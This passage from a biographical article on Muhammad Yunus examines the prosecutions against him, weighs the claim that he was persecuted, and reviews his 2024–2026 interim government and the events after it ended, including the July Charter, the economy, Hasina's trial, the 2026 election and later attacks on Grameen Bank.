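The workers had a reasonable claim to the money. When the High Court refused to quash the prosecution in 2022, it asked why a company that earned profits would not give its workers "a very insignificant part" of them. But the law was unclear. The profit-sharing chapter had originally covered only industrial companies, and a 2013 amendment seems to have removed that limit while leaving related provisions in place. Civil courts settle questions like this, and one was already considering it.

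The case against Yunus personally was much weaker. Under the Labour Act, a director is guilty of a company's offence only if he was "actively concerned in the conduct of the business". The court relied mainly on company documents that gave the board full control. That reasoning applies equally to all eight directors, but the inspectors had charged only four.

On 1 January 2024, six days before a general election, the labour court convicted all four and sentenced them to six months in prison. According to Barta24's *Order of suspending Dr. Yunus' sentence is invalid*, the judge imposed only a fine of 25,000 taka for offences under the Act's general penalty clause, which covered the three breaches in the table, and the prison term was for a fourth offence, failing to keep proper records. The inspector's complaint had cited the section on record-keeping once, in passing, without describing what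 anyone had done wrong, as a prosecution witness admitted. The Clooney Foundation concluded that this violated Yunus's right to know the charges against him. It is hard to disagree, since he can't have prepared a proper defence to the only charge that carried a prison sentence.

Yunus stayed free on bail while he appealed. At the parties' request, the Labour Appellate Tribunal moved its next hearing forward from 14 August 2024, and it acquitted all four on 7 August, two days after Hasina fled and one day before Yunus took office. The acquittal was genuine, but the appeal met little opposition. The Financial Express' *Dr Yunus cleared of all charges* (2024) reported that the official who had taken over the complaint appeared without a lawyer.

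### Corruption, tax and the smaller cases

In May 2023 the Anti-Corruption Commission, a state body, began prosecuting Yunus and others over the settlement his company had paid to end the workers' suits. It accused them of misappropriating 25.22 crore taka through a fake agreement. The agreement named a bank account that had not yet formally opened, and some of the money had gone to union leaders, and from them to lawyers. Yunus was also being prosecuted for withholding the workers' money.

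His lawyer argued that the company had paid the money directly into workers' accounts. According to press reports cited by the Clooney Foundation, each worker had also signed a letter accepting a 6% deduction for the union's legal and other expenses. The account number looks odd, but if the workers agreed to the deduction, it's hard to identify anyone the directors stole from.

The High Court refused to quash the case on 24 July 2024, according to UNB. On 11 August, three days after Yunus took office, the commission applied to withdraw it and a judge agreed. The Daily Star's *Prof Yunus acquitted in graft case* was formally correct, because Bangladeshi law treats a withdrawal after the court has framed charges as an acquittal. The acquittal did not mean that a judge had weighed the evidence and found him innocent. One of his co-defendants, Nurjahan Begum, was by then in his cabinet.

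BFirst's *SC dismisses money laundering case against Yunus* reported that his lawyers still pursued an appeal and questioned the withdrawal in court. On 23 April 2025 the Appellate Division quashed the proceedings (BSS's *SC quashes graft case proceedings against Dr Yunus, 6 others* (2025)). This was a stronger result for Yunus than the withdrawal because it came from judges, although he headed the government at the time.

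Yunus also faced tax disputes. In 2012 Hasina ordered an inquiry into his finances and alleged that he had received earnings, including his Nobel money and book royalties, without the government's permission. In February 2024 a court told him to pay $4.5 million in outstanding taxes, according to another press report cited by the Clooney Foundation. This was not a conviction for tax evasion.

Five former employees of Grameen Communications, another of the Grameen companies, brought complaints against Yunus under the Labour Act. One of them, Emranul Haque, had applied to register a trade union in April 2019, and in June the company told him it would not renew his contract. The labour court ordered Yunus's arrest that October when he failed to appear, and the High Court stayed the order within a week. On 24 October 2024 the High Court quashed all five complaints, and in December the Appellate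 Division rejected the state's attempt to appeal (The Financial Express' *SC upholds HC verdict scrapping five cases against Dr Yunus*). Quashing the complaints left open whether the company had got rid of employees for organising a union.

In the same October session the High Court quashed a defamation case, apparently one that a politician from a small left-wing party had brought over Yunus's 2007 remark to AFP. The court held that the complainant had meant to harass Yunus, according to Bangladesh Post's *HC dismisses 6 cases against Dr Yunus* (2024). In a separate prosecution, Dhaka's city corporation alleged that Grameen Danone's yogurt contained less fat than the law required, and Yunus had to appear in court in January 2011. His lawyer called the allegation "false and baseless".

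### The claim of persecution

The Clooney Foundation judged the labour prosecution by a test from the European Court of Human Rights. Bangladesh is not subject to that court, but the test is sensible. A government may have both a proper and an improper reason for prosecuting someone, and the test is which reason predominated. Under this test, Yunus could have broken the Labour Act and still have been persecuted.

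Hasina's statements are some of the best evidence for an improper motive. Jamaica Observer's *Bangladesh court OKs Yunus’ dismissal from bank* (2011) reported at the time of his removal that she had accused Yunus and other microlenders of "sucking blood" from poor borrowers. In 2022 she accused him of blocking a World Bank loan for a bridge over the Padma, and said he should be "plunged into the Padma River twice". In August 2023, during the labour trial, she implied that he was corrupt.

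That trial was also tellingly fast. It went from framed charges to a verdict in less than seven months, while Bangladesh's courts had still not resolved the cases over the Rana Plaza and Tazreen factory disasters, which killed more than 1,100 workers, after ten years. A former labour court judge estimated that the inspectors' department brought fewer than 5% of the court's cases. The foundation also found it suspicious that the verdict came on New Year's Day, when observers would be busy, but the date proves very little.

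The number of cases against Yunus is weaker evidence of political retaliation than it appears. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2023) counted more than 150 since the Awami League came to power, and called the labour prosecution "a form of political retaliation". Other counts go as high as 174, including 172 civil cases. But 106 Grameen Telecom employees had each sued over the same 5% profit share. If the totals include those suits, as seems likely, then workers seeking payment brought most of the cases, not the government.

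Barack Obama and Ban Ki-moon, a former UN Secretary-General, signed open letters that described the recent cases as "continuous judicial harassment", according to the Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Bangladesh’s Labour Appellate Tribunal Should Overturn Conviction of Nobel Laureate Muhammad Yunus*. Such letters show how well connected Yunus was, but they add little to the evidence. Obaidul Quader, an Awami League leader, answered such criticism by dismissing Amnesty as hostile and saying that a relative of the BNP's Tarique Rahman worked there (The Business Standard's *Amnesty, TIB, and Shujan harbour hostility towards govt*), but this has no bearing on whether the trial was fair.

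The government's better argument is that the rules already existed. The retirement age was in Grameen's own regulations, and the duty to share profits was in the Labour Act. Yunus had run the bank for more than a decade without the required approval, and Grameen Telecom's workers got their money only after going to court. The claim of persecution is strong for the labour and corruption prosecutions, which targeted a few directors personally over a dispute that the company was settling or had already settled. It is plausible for the 2011 removal, where the law mostly supported the government but the timing counted against it, and weak for the suits that workers brought themselves.

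The reversals after August 2024 are equally consistent with judges being free to decide properly once Hasina's pressure was gone and with judges deferring to whoever was in power. The High Court had refused to quash the corruption case less than two weeks before she fell. The state did contest the quashing of the Grameen Communications complaints while Yunus led the government, so not everyone deferred to him. But later trials under the interim government also worried the International Bar Association's human rights institute, which warned that the justice system was still "at risk of being used as an instrument of political contestation".

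## Chief Adviser, 2024–2026, and after

In June 2024 the High Court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war. Students saw the quota as patronage for Awami League families and began protesting in July. Police and armed party supporters attacked them, the government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew, and the protests became a revolt against Hasina. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. The interim government's official list had 834 names.

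On 3 August the student leaders reduced their demands to one, Hasina's resignation. On 5 August, as crowds marched on her residence, she fled to India by helicopter. The students rejected any military-backed government and named Yunus, then in Paris, as their choice. President Mohammed Shahabuddin agreed. Yunus flew home on 8 August and took the oath that evening.

In October 2026 Shafiqul Alam, who had been Yunus's press secretary in office, said that student leaders had approached Yunus two days before Hasina left, according to Hindustan Times' *Yunus aide says Bangladesh student leaders reached out* (2026). Indiablooms' *Behind Hasina's ouster* (2026) called these "secret talks". By then, 3 August, the students were already demanding her resignation in public, so it would have been natural for them to ask who should replace her, and the talks need not suggest a plot. Alam's account doesn't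 show that Yunus had any part in starting the uprising, which was already a month old. It does fit poorly with what Yunus told the Financial Times in January 2025, that the students first called him after she had gone.

Some people had tried to install someone other than Yunus as Chief Adviser, Asif Nazrul said in an interview carried by Manab Zamin (2026). Nazrul, a law professor, attended the meetings at army headquarters and the president's palace and became Yunus's law adviser.

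### The legal basis

The constitution had not provided for a government like his since caretaker governments were abolished in 2011. The president therefore asked the Supreme Court for an opinion under Article 106, which lets him refer questions of law to it. The judges answered that, with the prime minister gone and parliament dissolved, he could appoint a Chief Adviser and other advisers to keep the state running.

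That opinion solved the immediate problem but set no end date for the interim government. The constitution requires an election within 90 days after parliament is dissolved, but Yunus governed for eighteen months. The BNP pressed for a vote by December 2025. His government replied that the uprising had given it a mandate for reform, and that a quick election run by the institutions Hasina had left behind would not be fair. Yunus first offered April 2026, then moved the vote to February after meeting the BNP's leader, Tarique Rahman, in London.

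Without a parliament, the government made law through ordinances. This let Yunus change a great deal quickly, but the ordinances would lapse unless the next parliament approved them.

### How the July Charter came about

His government set up eleven expert commissions on the constitution, elections, the courts, the police and other subjects. In February 2025 it added a National Consensus Commission, chaired by Yunus with the political scientist Ali Riaz as vice-chair, to ask about thirty parties which of the main recommendations they could accept. The result was the July Charter, a list of 84 proposals that about two dozen parties signed on 17 October 2025. The National Citizen Party, which student leaders had founded, refused to sign that day because it wanted a legal guarantee first. The Awami League had no part in the talks.

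Under the charter:

- nobody could be prime minister for more than ten years in total;
- caretaker governments would return;
- the president would gain some powers of appointment, and the courts more independence;
- parliament would gain an upper house of 100 members, with seats shared out by each party's national vote.

The upper house caused the most disagreement. Bangladesh elects its existing house by constituency, so a party can win a huge majority of seats on a much smaller share of the vote, and with two thirds of the seats it can change the constitution alone. Under the charter, an amendment would also need a majority in the upper house, and a party would need roughly half the national vote to hold that majority by itself. The BNP, which expected to win the election, recorded its dissent.

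In November 2025 the government put the whole reform package into a single referendum question, so voters could not support term limits without also supporting an upper house. The BNP complained that the consensus commission had disregarded its dissents. As a compromise, Yunus let parties follow their own commitments on some of the disputed points, but he kept the proportional upper house.

### The economy

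Yunus took over an economy with high inflation, shrinking reserves and banks full of loans that politically connected borrowers were not repaying. The official figures moved in different directions:

| | Before or at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 11.7% (July 2024) | 8.5% (June 2025) |
| Foreign reserves, by the IMF's method | about $20 billion (July 2024) | about $27 billion (June 2025) |
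| Economic growth | 4.2% (2023–24) | under 4% (2024–25) |
| Bad loans as a share of bank lending | 12.6% (June 2024) | 35.7% (September 2025) |

The reserves are his government's clearest success, helped by a record $30 billion that Bangladeshis abroad sent home in 2024–25. His government's explanation for the alarming volume of bad loans is largely convincing: many had gone bad under Hasina, and banks had concealed them. The central bank also raised the figure by shortening the time before an unpaid loan counts as bad.

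The poverty figures are more awkward for Yunus, who had promised to abolish poverty. The Power and Participation Research Centre, a Dhaka think tank, surveyed about 8,000 households in May 2025 and put the poverty rate at 27.9%, compared with an official rate of 18.7% in 2022. These figures don't suggest that poverty fell under Yunus, but the two surveys used different methods and Hasina governed for most of the years between them, so it would be unfair to blame him for the whole increase.

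### Public order, minorities and the press

Public order was probably his government's weakest area. Ain o Salish Kendra, a Bangladeshi rights group, counted 197 people killed by mobs in 2025, up from 128 in 2024. In its defence, the government had inherited a broken police force. Crowds had attacked police stations during the uprising, 44 officers had died by the police's count, and many others had abandoned their posts. That defence weakened with time. In February 2025 a crowd demolished the Dhaka house of Hasina's father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, with heavy machinery. The government blamed a provocative speech by Hasina, which might explain why the crowd was angry but does not explain why the authorities failed to stop the demolition.

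The argument over attacks on minorities was mainly about motive. The Hindu Buddhist Christian Unity Council, which represents minorities, reported 2,010 attacks in the two weeks or so after Hasina's fall. In January 2025 Yunus's press office published the results of a police review. Of the 1,415 allegations police had investigated, they classed 1,234 as political, 20 as communal and 161 as false. The review therefore found that the great majority of the reported attacks had happened, but the government concluded that attackers had mostly targeted Awami League supporters who happened to be Hindu. That may well be true of many cases, but a Hindu family whose neighbours assume it backs the Awami League is still at risk partly because of its religion. In December 2025 a mob lynched a Hindu garment worker, Dipu Chandra Das, after an accusation of blasphemy. The government condemned the killing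 and police made arrests.

Journalists could criticise the government more freely than under Hasina, and Bangladesh rose from 165th to 149th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index between 2024 and 2025. But officials cancelled the accreditation of 167 journalists, and police held several pro-Hasina journalists on murder charges over deaths in the uprising. The government said that private citizens had filed those complaints. Many of the complaints did come from private citizens, but the state kept the accused in jail. In December 2025, after gunmen killed the activist Sharif Osman Hadi, mobs set fire to the offices of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star, the country's best-known newspapers. Yunus's government, which had failed to protect the journalists, said that attacking journalists meant attacking truth.

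### Justice for Hasina's victims, and Hasina's trial

His government did more to investigate its predecessor than most new governments do. It invited the UN investigators who produced the estimate of 1,400 deaths, joined the international convention against enforced disappearances, and set up a commission on people the security forces had secretly detained or killed. In January 2026 the commission reported that it had confirmed 1,569 disappearances from Hasina's time in office.

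The prosecutions are harder to judge. On 17 November 2025 a special tribunal in Dhaka sentenced Hasina to death for crimes against humanity during the uprising. She was in India, and a state-appointed lawyer defended her. Her former police chief pleaded guilty and testified against her. The UN's findings are strong independent evidence for the charge that her government killed protesters systematically. They don't make the trial fair, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch objected to the process and the sentence. The government replied that the trial was open and that Hasina could have come home to defend herself. A defendant who stays away gives up some protections, but because Hasina faced the death penalty, the court had even more reason to let her choose her own lawyer.

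In May 2025 the government banned all Awami League activity until the tribunal had finished trying the party and its leaders, and the Election Commission suspended the party's registration. The order did not dissolve the party, although some reports, including The New Indian Express' *End attacks on Grameen Bank branches, says Yunus* (2026), describe it as "disbanded". The government argued that the ban protected witnesses and national security. The UN human rights office had advised against banning parties, and its advice was sound because prosecutors could have charged the people responsible for the killings without taking away the choice of millions of voters.

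### Decisions that favoured Grameen bodies

While Yunus was in office, several Grameen bodies obtained things they wanted from the state:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The tax authority exempted Grameen Bank from income tax until the end of 2029 |
| January 2025 | Grameen Employment Services received a licence to recruit workers for jobs abroad |
| Early 2025 | Samadhan, a Grameen Telecom subsidiary, received a licence for digital payments |
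| March 2025 | The government approved a private Grameen University |
| April–May 2025 | An ordinance cut the state's share of Grameen Bank from 25% to 10% |

Critics saw a head of government helping organisations he had founded. Alam replied that Yunus owned no shares in any of them and that the applications had followed normal procedures, some after years of obstruction under Hasina. His reply has some merit, since Grameen Bank had been exempt from tax for most of its existence, until the end of 2020, and the cut in the state's share moved ownership to borrowers rather than to Yunus. The state's share was still 10% in November 2026, nine months into the BNP government, according to central bank figures published in NewsNext.

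But a conflict of interest doesn't require personal profit. Officials deciding these applications knew that Yunus was their boss, and some people worked for both the government and his organisations. Lamiya Morshed, who runs his think tank, the Yunus Centre, was also the government's coordinator for the UN's development goals. The charge of self-enrichment is weak, but there is a much stronger case that Yunus showed poor judgement, because he could have asked the Grameen bodies to wait until he left office or handed the decisions to an independent panel. He also benefited personally from an order his government made before it stepped down, which The New Indian Express reported, assigning the state's elite Special Security Force to guard him until 17 February 2027. The attacks described below make that order easier to defend.

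### The election and the handover

The campaign was violent: police recorded five deaths and more than 600 injuries, according to Dawn's *Bangladesh’s Yunus announces resignation, end of interim govt* (2026). Voting on 12 February 2026 was largely peaceful. The seat counts vary because some sources count parties and others count alliances:

| | Party alone | With allies |
|---|---|---|
| BNP | 209 | 212 |
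| Jamaat-e-Islami, the largest Islamist party | 68 | 77 |

Sinico (2026), in *Bangladesh's new prime minister sworn in after landslide win*, reports that the BNP alliance won 212 seats in the 350-seat parliament. Voters directly elect only 300 members, and parties share the other 50 seats, which are reserved for women, in proportion to their results. The alliance therefore won about 71% of the directly elected seats.

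Turnout was 59.44%, against an official figure of about 42% in Hasina's last election, which the BNP boycotted. Pearl Pandya, an analyst at the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, says in its *Tarique Rahman sworn in as Bangladeshi Prime minister* (2026) that this was "enough to blunt" the Awami League's claim that the result was illegitimate. That seems fair. The vote was far more competitive than any under Hasina since 2009, but it wasn't fully open, because the Awami League, one of the two historically dominant parties, could not stand.

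Voters approved the July Charter in the referendum the same day. On 16 February Yunus announced in a farewell broadcast that the interim government was stepping down. He congratulated Rahman, called the election a "benchmark", and asked that free speech and democratic practice continue. He was less conciliatory about Hasina, saying young people had freed the country "from the grip of a demon" (Arab News' *Bangladesh’s Yunus announces resignation, end of interim government* (2026)). Rahman took office the next day.

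### The charter in the new parliament

The wording of the referendum made the charter binding on the winning parties. The new members were to take two oaths, one as members of parliament and one as members of a Constitution Reform Council that would write the changes. Jamaat and its allies took both. The BNP's members took only the first, and the council stalled at once, according to the news site bdnews24's *'Hope for highest possible gain,' says Asif Nazrul after constitution committee meeting* (2026).

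After street protests by the opposition, the BNP government instead set up a parliamentary committee on constitutional reform under the home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed. By 24 October it had met nine times and consulted parties, academics and lawyers on matters such as caretaker governments and Article 70, which restricts members of parliament from voting against their party, but the opposition had sent nobody. Nazrul, who had helped design the original reforms, told reporters that any positive change would be a gain.

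The BNP has little need to compromise. With its proportional share of the reserved seats, its alliance would hold roughly

$$212 + 50 \times \frac{212}{300} \approx 247$$

of 350 seats, more than the 234 needed for a two-thirds majority. It can amend the constitution on its own, and the upper house that voters approved would take that power away. Eight months after the election, the charter's most important check on the government still depended on the government's goodwill.

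### Events since he left office

On 12 October 2026 a group of Hasina's supporters surrounded Yunus at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Video shows officials of the Awami League's New York branch and the party's US youth wing standing in front of him, and one man shouting that Yunus had killed a thousand police officers. That is more than twenty times the police's own count of officers killed, and all or most of those deaths came before Yunus took office. Morshed, who was travelling with him, said Yunus was unharmed (bdnews24's *Yunus ‘suffered no harm’ after JFK airport harassment* (2026)). Three days later Hillary Clinton presented him with an award at Georgetown University before about 400 guests, as Manab Zamin's *ড. ইউনূসকে ‘হিলারি ক্লিনটন অ্যাওয়ার্ড’ প্রদান* (2026) reported.

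Yunus may also face a lawsuit. Tulip Siddiq, a British Labour MP and Hasina's niece, resigned as a Treasury minister in January 2025 over her links to her aunt's government. In December a Dhaka court sentenced her in absentia to two years in prison for influencing Hasina to give her family a plot of land. She denies doing so. In November 2026 she said she was considering legal action against Yunus for "malicious prosecution", according to bdnews24's *Tulip Siddiq considering legal action against Yunus over Bangladesh prosecution* (2026). She says that nobody answered her lawyers' requests for details of the allegations. The Clooney Foundation found a similar fault in Yunus's own trial. A claim in England would still be difficult, because she would normally have to show that Yunus was behind the prosecution and that it had ended in her favour, and so far she stands convicted.

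The violence in Bangladesh is more serious. On 18 November someone set fire to Yunus's family home in Chittagong. The New Indian Express attributes the fire to suspected Awami League supporters. Police arrested hundreds of people before a shutdown the party had called (Arab Times' *Bangladesh faces fresh political unrest* (2026)).

Attackers also hit Grameen Bank almost daily. An internal memo recorded 97 attacks on its branches and offices between 10 and 23 November, and the central bank counted 104 damaged branches by 25 November, about 4% of the total. Twenty-nine closed for security reasons, just as farmers needed loans for the winter rice crop.

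The government blames the Awami League. Yunus said the pattern suggested that "someone at a higher level" was directing the attackers. There is decent evidence that Hasina's supporters took part in some attacks. In Kashiani, in her home district of Gopalganj, a branch manager told Al Jazeera, in a report carried by the Dominican Republic Post, that about a dozen men had arrived with machetes and petrol, and that he had heard Awami League slogans and calls to burn "Yunus's den". Witnesses also blamed party activists for an attack in nearby Muksudpur on 29 November, though bdnews24 could not reach the local police chief for comment (*Grameen Bank branch in Gopalganj’s Muksudpur attacked, vandalised* (2026)).

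None of this shows who, if anyone, gave the orders. Politics may not have been the only motive. The men in Kashiani burned about 40 sacks of documents and, according to the manager, said nobody would have to repay their loans once the records were gone.

On 2 December attackers struck another branch in the same subdistrict. Its manager said people from an Awami League march had smashed the furniture and burned documents in the road. Police confirmed the attack but said nobody had yet filed a complaint, according to bdnews24's Bangla edition (2026). Amar Ujala's *सुलग रहा बांग्लादेश* (2026) reports that Hasina, still under sentence of death, plans to return to Bangladesh on 16 December.
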